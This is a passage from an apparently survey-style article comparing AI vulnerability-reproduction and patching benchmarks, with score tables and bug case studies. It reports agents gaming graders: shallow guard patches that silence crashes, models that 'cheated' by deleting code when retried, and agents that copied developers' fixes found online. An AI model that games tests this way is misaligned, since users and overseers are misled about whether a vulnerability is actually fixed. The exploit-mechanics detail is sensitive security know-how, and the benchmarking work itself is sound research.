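The first file's chunk length of zero fits the description, since it is less than five, but the file did not crash the program. The old code reads a chunk only if its length is greater than zero, so it skipped this one. The second file passes that check and causes the overflow. It differs from OSS-Fuzz's original PoC only in its last byte.

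GPT-4.1 found the faulty function with one command because the description named it. Making a file that passed the checks before the bug but would have failed the missing check was harder. GPT-4.1's first file was harmless, and it then triggered the bug by changing one number, so it is unclear whether it understood why the first file had failed.

### The length of the input

Most CyberGym bugs need a longer file than this one. The median length of the original PoCs is 259 bytes, and the longest is one megabyte. Wang and colleagues grouped the tasks by PoC length and calculated each group's success rate.

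| Length of the original PoC | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 bytes | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| 10 to 99 bytes | 11.1% | 22.9% |
| 100 to 999 bytes | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 bytes | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 bytes | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| 100,000 bytes or more | 2.7% | 12.3% |

Both models solved around half of the tasks with the shortest PoCs. GPT-4.1's rate fell to about 5 percent for PoCs of 100 to 999 bytes. Roughly two-thirds of the benchmark's tasks have PoCs longer than 100 bytes. Wang and colleagues explain that a longer PoC usually means the program parses a more complicated format, so an agent has more to get right before its input reaches the bug.

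The length of a PoC may matter less than its format. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well on PoCs of more than 100,000 bytes as on those of 1,000 to 10,000, which would be odd if every extra byte made the task harder. The file a fuzzer produces is also not necessarily the shortest one that triggers the bug, so an agent can sometimes trigger it with a much smaller file. The clearest contrast in the table is between tiny inputs and all the others.

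These results agree with the comparison of levels. The description is equally specific about location whether the input is 8 bytes long or 8,000. Programs with complicated formats may well have more code to search, but that alone would not explain why models usually failed even when they had the location.

### SEC-bench and its successor

SEC-bench gives the agent more information than CyberGym's main task does, because its description includes the sanitizer's report. In the published version of the paper, Lee and colleagues report a best PoC rate of 18.0 percent (36 of the 200 bugs), from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands. The same model and scaffold scored 11.9 percent on CyberGym. With so few successes, the SEC-bench rate has a margin of error of about five points, and the two benchmarks use different bugs and graders. Still, the result fits the pattern in which a crash report helps a little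 but leaves most tasks unsolved.

Lee and colleagues also compared three models and three scaffolds on a subset of 80 bugs, and the best PoC rate was 12.5 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands solved 7 of the 80 (8.8 percent), compared with 36 of all 200 (18 percent). If its runs were consistent, it solved 29 of the other 120 (24 percent). Either the subset was harder than the rest or results vary a great deal from run to run, so the 80-bug scores are not a good basis for estimating scores on the whole benchmark.

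They attribute most failures to the precision needed to trigger a memory error. An agent has to put particular bytes in particular positions and reason about how the program lays out its memory. Agents rarely used a debugger to help with this, and long build logs made the information they needed hard to find. These results, like CyberGym's first scores, come from models that are now old.

The group's second benchmark, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. The paper criticizes tests like CyberGym on several grounds. A fuzz target accepts a string of bytes at one narrow entry point, so an agent can succeed by altering those bytes without auditing much code. The supplied descriptions and crash reports can name the vulnerable function, which a person hunting for bugs would not know. The differential test can also reject a valid PoC.

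SEC-bench Pro has 344 bugs in large systems: 103 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's) and 137 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source paths to examine, the type of vulnerability and the type of error to expect. It has 90 minutes to write a program that triggers the bug, and the prompt forbids fuzzing.

| Model | V8 (103) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux (137) | All (344) |
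|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 201 (58.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 134 (39.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 106 (30.8%) |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 (3.8%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 (2.3%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 (0.6%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31 percent of these bugs, compared with 67 or 74 percent on CyberGym. It ran out of time on 208 of the 344 bugs, so the time limit explains part of the difference. The open-weight models in the last three rows solved almost none of them.

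Linux was easier than the browser engines for the stronger models, again because of the path to the bug. A program reaches a kernel bug by making system calls, documented requests to the operating system, in the right order. A JavaScript program can only influence an engine indirectly, by making it compile, optimize and rearrange data until the engine reaches the internal state in which the bug appears. This is a harder version of the problem GPT-4.1 had with long PoCs.

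### Does the differential test reject too much?

Lee and colleagues graded SEC-bench Pro by running each PoC on the vulnerable version, the fixed version and the latest version. A language model read the three results and decided whether the PoC had triggered the intended bug. People corrected its mistakes, and the model had 99.1 percent precision and 97.2 percent recall against their verdicts.

A strict differential rule would have rejected 204 (44 percent) of the six models' 464 valid successes. It would have rejected 56 of GPT-5.5's 106 successes on Linux. The strongest models had the most successes to lose, so the rule would also have narrowed their apparent lead over the weaker ones.

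The strict rule in this experiment required the fixed version to exit cleanly, while CyberGym requires only that it produce no sanitizer crash, so the result does not mean that CyberGym rejects 44 percent of valid answers. Some of the 204 rejections happened because the fixed version ended with a harmless error code, which CyberGym would accept. Ding and Wu found that CyberGym's own rule accepted several times as many PoCs for the wrong bug as it rejected for the right one. The rule seems to err toward leniency on OSS-Fuzz libraries and toward strictness on kernels and browsers, where the patched system is more likely to fail in some other way.

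### What happens without a description?

*CyberBench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce OSS-Fuzz bugs without a description. Vals AI, a company that runs independent evaluations of AI models, built its 60 PoC tasks and 56 repair tasks from crashes later than those in CyberGym. In the PoC tasks, the agent receives the source code, the compiled fuzz target and some task metadata, so the setting resembles CyberGym's Level 0. The grader applies the differential test where it is valid.

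On 5 November 2026, a model listed as Wonder led with 80.36 percent overall, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with 77.98 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86 percent. Two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, scored 75.24 percent and 72.08 percent.

These figures combine reproduction and repair, but it is possible to work out roughly how much each contributed. The published totals fit an equal-weight average of the two pass rates. If each model had one attempt per task, only two combinations give Wonder's total:

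(45/60 + 48/56) ÷ 2 = 80.36%

(60/60 + 34/56) ÷ 2 = 80.36%

Wonder therefore triggered at least 75 percent of the bugs without a description. The same calculation gives at least 70 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and at least 67 percent for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5 percent at CyberGym's Level 0. The bugs are different, but that alone is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

This is better evidence of localization than a CyberGym score, since the description gives no clues to where the faulty code is. It is still indirect, because an agent might find a crash by trying many inputs, as a fuzzer does, and the grader does not check whether the agent identified the cause.

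The general level of CyberBench scores is more informative than the ranking. The benchmark has so few tasks that the 23 entries scoring between 70 and 81 percent are hard to tell apart. Vals AI also counts refusals as failures, so a low score can reflect a company's policy on security work more than its model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.07 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36 percent with its usual safeguards and 74.58 percent under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes them for vetted users.

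Anthropic has an internal test with a similar aim, also named OSS-Fuzz. A model gets one of about 830 fuzz targets from 228 projects and must find and exploit a vulnerability, with no hint about where to look. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 produced at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7 percent of trials, compared with 80.0 percent for Mythos 5 and 79.4 percent for Opus 5. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 reached 61.5 percent, according to Epoch AI. Any memory-safety crash earns credit, so this test is more lenient than CyberGym's Level 0. The three newest models' scores are so close that this test, too, may be nearing its ceiling for finding crashes.

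### Could the models have memorized the bugs?

CyberGym's bugs are public, and models may have been trained on the code, the reports or the fixes. Wang and colleagues checked for this by dividing the tasks at each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model that relied on memory should do worse on bugs that became public after that date.

| Model | Solved before the cutoff | Solved after the cutoff | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
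|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the cutoff had no effect, and none of the four is small enough to count as significant. Three of the models did slightly better on the later bugs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell by about two-fifths. It succeeded on 8 of 142 later tasks, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 11 percent. That interval includes the earlier rate of 9.7 percent, but it also includes a drop of two-thirds, so there are too few later bugs to rule out a substantial effect of memory on GPT-4.1.

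Lee and colleagues made a similar check on SEC-bench with 15 bugs from before the cutoff and 15 from after. GPT-4o produced one working PoC for the earlier bugs and none for the later ones, while Claude 3 Haiku produced none for either group. These numbers are too small to detect memorization.

This comparison is no longer possible for current models, because there is no later group of bugs to compare with. CyberGym's newest bug dates from 21 April 2025, and all 1,507 of its bugs became public before the training data of Claude Mythos 5.1 ends in June 2026. The 2025 results are weak evidence about scores of 83 percent or more, because a stronger model trained on later data could remember more. CyberBench's newer bugs reduce the risk that models remember them, and since version 1.1 it has also kept agents offline so they cannot look up a fix while they work.

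Memorization probably helps models less with reproducing bugs than with repairing them. A fix is a few lines of text that many websites copy, while a PoC is often a binary file that is unlikely to be in the training data.

### From known bugs to unknown ones

The best evidence against memorization is that agents also find zero-days, bugs nobody has reported. Some turned up by accident during CyberGym's evaluation. Wang and colleagues collected 759 PoCs that had crashed the fixed version of a program, which normally counts as a failure, and ran them on the latest version of each project. Of these, 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates, they had nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

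They then searched for new bugs on purpose. They gave OpenHands the latest source code of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, but no bug descriptions. The projects have 1,748 fuzz targets in total.

| Model | Crashes | Confirmed zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 56 | 22 |

The models had four bugs in common, so this search produced 25 distinct zero-days. The nine found by accident bring the total to 34. (The paper's introduction gives ten accidental finds, but only nine fits the total.) The preprint had reported 15. Developers had fixed ten of the bugs by the time the final paper appeared.

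These finds show that reproduction skill carries over to bugs that no training data could contain. OSS-Fuzz had been testing the same projects, in some cases for years. Wang and colleagues also argue that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on both the benchmark and the search for new bugs. Two models are too few to establish that, since a generally stronger model would probably do better at both even if the skills had little in common.

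Lee and colleagues made similar discoveries while building and running SEC-bench Pro. They found two previously unknown bugs in V8, and one in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported. One of the V8 bugs let code escape the engine's sandbox, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for it.

Higher benchmark scores have not always led to more discoveries. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability, along with four false positives, in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that AI scanners had already checked. Across 21 organizations, including companies that used Mythos Preview, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262 percent above the 2025 level. Much of that increase may come from the money spent on searching, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models.

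In CyberGym's searches, the agents produced crashes, and Wang and colleagues analyzed the root causes by hand to decide which crashes were new bugs and which were duplicates. Of GPT-5's 56 crashes, 22 were distinct zero-days. Because people did this analysis, the results don't show whether the agents could tell how many bugs they had found.

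## Does a working patch show that the agent found the cause?

A test that asks for a repair should measure root-cause analysis better than one that asks for a PoC, because a programmer usually has to find a defect before correcting it. GPT-5.4, given a crash to work from, wrote a passing patch for 87.1 percent of the bugs in CyberGym-E2E. But a patch can stop a crash and leave the defect in the code, and few benchmarks check for this. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded eleven agents more strictly. On average, their patches stopped the original crash in 83.1 percent of tasks but correctly repaired the bug in only 45.3 percent.

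### How a patch can mislead

Two patches would stop the crash in the invented table program. One corrects the size on line 2, and to write it an agent must trace the error back to its cause. The other stops the loop early and loses most of the table, and an agent can write it after reading only the top of the crash report.

An agent can also identify the cause and still write a patch that doesn't work, which makes the low scores of 2025 hard to interpret. On SEC-bench, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, repaired 34.0 percent of the 200 bugs. On the 80-bug subset, nine combinations of model and scaffold scored between 11.2 and 33.8 percent. Lee and colleagues found that 62 percent of the failures in OpenHands were patches in an invalid format. In one case, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines where the other scaffolds changed fewer than ten. Some failures did come from a wrong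 diagnosis. On one mruby bug, an agent blamed a single file, while the reference fix changed three.

### CyberGym-E2E with and without a crash report

Shi and colleagues ran agents with a supplied crash (patch-only) and without one (end-to-end), limiting each task to 90 minutes and $10. The table gives success rates in percent. In the end-to-end setting, the agent must produce a crash (S1) and then a patch that stops it (S2), passes the developers' tests (S3) and also stops the original PoC (S4).

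| Model and scaffold | Tasks | Patch-only | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 615 | 68.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 77.4 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 82.3 | 24.9 | 21.9 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 615 | 77.6 | 29.6 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 615 | 58.5 | 30.2 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 6.5 |
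| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 920 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 920 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 920 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 22.2 |

Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3 percent of the crashes it was given, but found and repaired a bug of its own in only 19.2 percent of tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck, and that an exact stack trace makes it straightforward to locate and fix a bug. Results from the later stages support this conclusion. GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9 percent of tasks and reached S3 in 65.9 percent, so it repaired about 97 percent of the bugs it found. The rate was 95 percent for Opus 4.6 and 92 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are higher than the patch-only scores, probably because an agent that chooses its own bug tends to find an easy one.

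Newer models have narrowed the gap, and the spending limit accounts for some of what remains, since Opus 4.6 reached S3 in 62.6 percent of tasks without the limit. Working from a crash log is still clearly the easier task, but it is less clear how much of that task is diagnosis. The log gives the agent the crash site, and the agent can rerun the PoC until a change stops the crash. The patch-only grader then uses that same PoC, along with the developers' tests, so an agent that only blocked the crash can get the same result as one that reasoned back to the defect.

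### Why few agents repaired the recorded bug

Only about a third of the GPT-5.4 runs that reached S3 also reached S4, compared with 41 percent for Opus 4.6 and 47 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shi and colleagues say the other runs missed S4 mainly because a project often contains several bugs and the agent repaired one other than the recorded bug. The prompt doesn't identify the recorded bug, so an agent that finds another real bug has done what it was asked to do, and a low S4 score is not evidence of poor diagnosis.

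Shi and colleagues also note that one root cause can produce several crashes. If the table program had a second function that wrote to the undersized table, an agent might find an input that crashes there and add a check to that function. Its patch would stop its own PoC and could pass the tests. But the original PoC would still crash the program in `fill_table`, so the agent would fail S4, having found the recorded defect without repairing it. Shi and colleagues count both this outcome and the repair of a separate bug as valid successes, but only the second should count. They don't report how many runs fall into each group, so some of the difference between S3 and S4 may come from patches that missed the cause. Comparing the agent's crash with the original one, as Ding and Wu did for CyberGym, would help separate the two groups.

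### Guards at the crash site

Shi and colleagues observed that a small fraction of the successful patches were shallow. These patches add a check, often called a guard, at the crash site and leave the defect untouched. The benchmark counts them as successes because they pass every stage. Shi and colleagues don't report the number of shallow patches, but they recommend that people review agents' patches before using them.

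The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, provides some evidence of how often wrong patches pass this kind of grader. Experts planted 63 new vulnerabilities in C and Java projects for the competition. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, correctly patched 33 of them. About 62 percent of its patches that passed compilation, testing and a rerun of the crash were correct, so roughly 20 passed every automatic check but were wrong. Shen and colleagues, citing the same competition, put the share of wrong patches at 16 to 38 percent for Team Atlanta's own system and Claude Code. These percentages are too high to ignore, but they can't be used to correct CyberGym-E2E's scores because its bugs and agents are different.

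An mruby bug from SEC-bench, CVE-2022-1276, shows how a guard can leave the cause of a bug unfixed. mruby compiles a Ruby program into simple instructions, which the interpreter's virtual machine then runs. A call with up to 14 arguments keeps them in separate slots, while a call with 15 or more packs them into an array. In some assignments, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two more slots, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. One check in the compiler used 14 instead, so with 13 ordinary arguments it left all 15 values unpacked. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine treated the first value as the address of an array and read outside the memory it was allowed to use.

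The developers corrected the check in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the crash site, that the value is an array. This stops the PoC, and SEC-bench accepts the patch. Shen and colleagues found that two problems remain. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way without the new check, so a similar assignment to an array instead of a string still causes an out-of-bounds read. And if the first argument is itself an array, it passes the new check. The virtual machine then uses its contents as the whole argument list and computes a wrong answer without crashing.

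The sanitizer report for this bug points only to the virtual machine. Agents seem to follow such reports closely. On SEC-bench, 81 percent of the patches that Codex wrote with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the stack trace. In 92 of the 300 tasks in the benchmark's current version, the developers fixed the bug outside the trace. For 64 percent of those 92 tasks (about 59, or a fifth of the benchmark), Codex's patch changed a function in the trace and still stopped the PoC.

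Some of those 59 patches may be correct. Shi and colleagues found that many successful agents fixed the same root cause as the developers but in a different place in the code. This supports their decision not to grade patches by similarity to the developers' patch, and Shen and colleagues don't grade that way either. The two groups disagree about how much of the program's behavior a grader has to test before calling a patch correct.

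### Comparing the repaired program with the developers' version

AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) built from 136 ARVO bugs, was an early attempt to test more behavior. Its grader first fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes to look for new crashes. It then runs the patched program and the developers' fixed version on the same inputs under a debugger. The two patches may change different functions, so the grader finds the closest function whose calls lead to both and compares the arguments, return values and local variables there. If the values differ, the patch fails.

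Meta tested AI patch generation on 113 of the simpler bugs, those whose root cause was confined to one function. Its patch generator gave a model the stack trace and the source code of the functions in that trace, and told the model to assume that one of those functions contained the defect. For every model, the patches stopped the crash in about 60 percent of cases, but only 5 to 11 percent passed the full set of checks. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, 61.1 percent stopped the crash and 5.3 percent passed every check.

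Even those low figures were too high. Security experts reviewed 44 Llama 4 Maverick patches that had passed the fuzzing and compared their verdicts with the automatic ones.

| | Program states match | Program states differ |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted the patch | 5 | 0 |
| Experts rejected the patch | 7 | 32 |

The comparison rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches but accepted the other seven, so most of the patches that passed were wrong. It can miss an error when none of the test inputs reaches the changed code, which happened with some bugs. Shi et al. and Shen et al. both object that it could also reject a correct patch, since two correct programs can have different intermediate values. It rejected no correct patches in Meta's sample, but there were only five, too few to rule this out.

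The models are now old, and the instruction to look only in the stack trace ruled out a correct diagnosis whenever the defect was elsewhere, which Meta listed as a limitation. Meta also found that models "cheated" more often, by removing or altering code to avoid the crash, when asked to retry within the same conversation. Repeated feedback from a PoC can evidently lead an agent to silence the crash.

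### What PatchBench found

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol now stops the PoC in 97.3 percent of SEC-bench's 300 tasks, so SEC-bench's grading can barely distinguish strong agents. Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make shallow repairs fail. They began with ARVO bugs and kept those whose fix lies outside the crash's stack trace. They also compared that trace with the list of functions active when the program first reached the code that needed fixing, and kept a bug only if at most half of the distinct functions across the two lists appeared in both.

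They then moved each bug into the newest version of its project that could still contain it and rewrote the surrounding code, for instance by renaming variables and moving conditions into new functions, so a patch that a model remembered from its training data would no longer fit. They also checked every reference fix by hand. In one discarded case, from the graphics library Skia, the commit ARVO had identified as the fix only changed how the fuzz target's input was interpreted. The result was 213 tasks from 32 projects.

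Shen and colleagues needed more than one PoC to grade a patch, so they fuzzed each vulnerable program for 20 minutes. Inputs that crashed the vulnerable version but not the reference version became additional PoCs, and inputs that crashed neither became harmless test cases. A correct patch must stop every PoC and pass the project's own tests. On the harmless inputs, it must also cause no sanitizer errors and produce the same output as the reference version. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each agent's patch passed these checks, with each column adding to the checks in the one before.

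| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Also stops the related PoCs | Also preserves correct behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| RoboDuck, another AIxCC system | 46.5 | 39.9 | 29.6 |
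| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1 | 65.9 | 45.3 |

Grading by the original PoC alone inflates the average success rate from 45.3% to 83.1%, a factor of 1.83. It also changes the ranking. GPT-5 in OpenHands stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash did, but repaired slightly fewer bugs. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent.

Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original PoC but failed later validation, 41 were incomplete checks near the crash site. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one list just before the program overflowed it, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different lists. The agents wrote patches like this even though the prompt had told them to fix the root cause.

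Other patches changed what the program did. Buttercup, another AIxCC system, stopped an overflow in the network-analysis library nDPI by deleting the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections. In Assimp, a library for loading 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. Shen and colleagues class this as a failure to locate the bug, but the agent could equally have examined the right loop and repaired it badly.

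Comparing outputs could also reject correct patches. To check, Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison, and none of them fixed the vulnerability. They did find that about 7 percent of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause in place, so Codex's true success rate is closer to 55 percent than the measured 59.

The factor of 1.83 applies to bugs that Shen and colleagues chose because a repair near the crash was unlikely to work, so the factor would probably be smaller on a typical set of OSS-Fuzz crashes. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a less selective study by researchers at Northwestern University, who took 112 bugs from 84 projects and ran the tests that maintainers had added with their fixes. Patches from the newest of three Claude models stopped about 90 percent of the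 crashes and passed the maintainers' tests on about 61 percent of the bugs, a factor of roughly 1.5.

### Copied fixes

An agent can also change exactly the right lines without having diagnosed anything, if it remembers or finds the developers' fix. To estimate how often this happens, Shen and colleagues designed a score, DiffBLEU, for the similarity between two patches:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × matching code + 0.3 × matching code, with keywords counting more + 0.2 × matching structure + 0.2 × matching data flow

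The similarity score ignores comments and differences in text messages, treats added and removed lines separately, and includes some of the surrounding code. Shen and colleagues counted a patch as memorized if it scored above 0.75. Three researchers had judged a sample of patches by eye, and this threshold flagged none that they considered different from the developers' version.

| Model and scaffold | Model alone, given the faulty code | Model in its scaffold, with the whole project |
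|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |

On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the agents' patches were very close to the developers' fix. Shen and colleagues suggest that a scaffold gives the model more context, which helps it recall the original patch. But the similarity doesn't prove recall, because a typical fix is only a few lines long, and two programmers who understand a missing length check may well write the same check. The agents could also compile the program and test their changes, so they may have matched the developers more often because they repaired more bugs correctly.

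On PatchBench, the share above the threshold fell to between 0 and 1.4 percent. This fits the memorization explanation, since the rewritten code made the old patches useless, but the tasks were also harder. About 40 percent of the patches scored zero, meaning they changed entirely different places from the reference fix. Patches by programmers who had never seen the fixes would show how much similarity to expect without memorization, but nobody appears to have collected a sample.

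Shi and colleagues checked for signs of memorization in CyberGym-E2E and found no significant difference between bugs disclosed before and after a model's training cutoff. However, they compared only end-to-end results, and a remembered fix would help most in the patch-only setting, where the agent already has the crash.

The Northwestern researchers found agents copying existing fixes directly. With web search enabled, one Claude Code agent downloaded the developers' fix within its first four actions. Another agent searched the project's history, found an earlier related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. A human developer might reasonably do the same, but the resulting patch is weak evidence that the agent could trace a new crash to its cause.

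### When the agent already has the cause

Some evidence on the reverse problem, a correct diagnosis followed by a bad repair, comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The company gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, including a use-after-free in Chrome and a privilege-escalation bug in the Linux kernel. Fixing each one required changes in several files, functions or code paths.

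Of 6,080 patches, 26.0 percent fixed the vulnerability cleanly and 20.1 percent fixed it but changed unrelated behavior. The other 53.9 percent left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both. When 1Password varied the information in the prompts, the clean rate rose to 31 percent with carefully checked information about the vulnerability and its fix, and fell to 15 percent with wrong information about the cause or the fix. Even with correct information, more than two-thirds of the patches were not clean fixes, so on bugs this complex, a failed repair is weak evidence that an agent misdiagnosed the bug.

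The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from six bugs, and success varied widely between them. The two models also graded the patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain that they averaged the models' verdicts because each graded its own work differently. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, the paper admits that the graders missed most of the defects they were meant to catch. If so, the true rate of clean fixes would be lower than 26 percent.

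Other criticism suggests that the study underrated the models. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarizes a Trail of Bits review, which found that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. Trail of Bits also found that 86 percent of patches blocked the supplied exploit, but acknowledged that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. The gap between that figure and 1Password's resembles the gap in PatchBench.

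### What a stronger check would need

Testing each patch against several PoCs for the same defect would expose many shallow patches, provided the agent can't see the additional PoCs while it works. In ten minutes per bug, Shen and colleagues found a median of 33 new PoCs with a fuzzer that stays close to the path of the original PoC, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing. The additional PoCs alone lowered the average success rate on PatchBench from 83.1 to 65.9 percent. ARVO already has some additional PoCs in its groups of crashes that share a fix commit.

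Functional tests catch patches that stop the crash by breaking something else, but only if they exercise the code around the defect. In a PHP bug described by Pogorelec, one patch corrected the logic and another rejected any unusual input, including calls PHP should accept. Both passed PHP's existing tests, and only the test the maintainers wrote for the fix distinguished them. CyberGym-E2E takes its tests from the fixed version of each project, so it may include some such tests, though Shi and colleagues don't say how many of the fixes came with one. Comparing outputs with a reference version, as PatchBench does, covers more behavior. Without that comparison, the agents' average success rate would have been 8.1 points higher.

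Neither of these checks would distinguish a lucky repair from a reasoned one, so a test of root-cause analysis should also ask the agent for the cause and check its answer. None of the repair benchmarks does this. Shi and colleagues suggest using a language model as an additional judge of patch quality, but the graders in the FLAWED study give reason not to rely on one alone. Expert review is more dependable but much slower. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once because people had to inspect the patches.

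A program could partly check an agent's diagnosis if the agent had to state a prediction based on it. In the mruby case, an agent that blames the compiler's packing check should predict that a similar assignment to an array will also crash the unpatched program. An agent that blames the virtual machine's handling of strings has no reason to expect that crash. Running the array assignment would show which agent was right, regardless of their patches.

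## How much of a score comes from the model, the scaffold and the budget?

Each published score is for a particular combination of model, scaffold and budget. Newer models have raised scores the most over time, but changing the scaffold or budget alone can double a score, especially when the agent has to find the bug itself. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 found and repaired a bug in 0.4 percent of tasks with a $1 limit per task and in 34.1 percent with no spending limit.

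### The same model in different scaffolds

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four scaffolds, with limits that kept the average cost near $2 a task. Two of the scaffolds, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent, are designed for capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs. EnIGMA solved 7.2 percent of the tasks, Codex 7.4, the Cybench agent 9.0 and OpenHands 9.4. The scores were similar, but OpenHands tended to chain several shell commands in one step, while the contest agents more often wrote scripts. Together the four solved 18.4 percent, so each missed many tasks that another solved.

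The gap was wider for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym-E2E. In the patch-only setting, it scored 77.4 percent in Claude Code and 68.9 percent in OpenHands. End to end, it reached S3 (a crash, a patch that stops it, and passing tests) in 10.6 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4 percent in OpenHands. Almost all of the end-to-end difference came from finding a bug. Sonnet 4.5 crashed the program in 18.1 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 9.3 percent in OpenHands, but after a crash it reached S3 at nearly the same rate, 59 percent in Claude Code and 58 percent in OpenHands.

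Shi and colleagues attribute this to how each scaffold loads source code into the model's context. OpenHands often read entire files, even when only a small part mattered. Claude Code searched with tools such as grep and read only the lines around the matches. It also kept a to-do list, which helped it avoid rereading files. Reading whole files fills the context and uses up the $10 budget sooner, so the agent can explore less of the program.

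In the GraphicsMagick example, GPT-4.1 used a targeted search and displayed only 152 lines of a source file that has more than 4,900. It did this in OpenHands, so that scaffold doesn't force an agent to read whole files, and whether an agent does so may depend partly on the model. Shi and colleagues based their explanation on logs and did not test it by changing only the search method. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code may also suit each other for other reasons, since Anthropic makes both.

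Lee and colleagues compared three models in three scaffolds on 80 SEC-bench bugs. The table gives the share of bugs repaired and the average cost per task.

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% ($1.29) | 31.2% ($0.61) | 20.0% ($0.44) |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% ($0.48) | 15.0% ($1.53) | 11.2% ($0.29) |
| o3-mini | 31.2% ($0.13) | 12.5% ($0.15) | 17.5% ($0.15) |

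In SWE-agent, o3-mini repaired nearly as many bugs as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a tenth of the cost, but in OpenHands it repaired fewer than half as many. Much of this difference has little to do with diagnosis, since most of OpenHands' failures were patches in an invalid format. Aider avoided format errors by using Git to produce its patches, but it more often returned no patch. SWE-agent also had the highest success rate at producing PoCs with every model, while Aider's never exceeded 1.2 percent.

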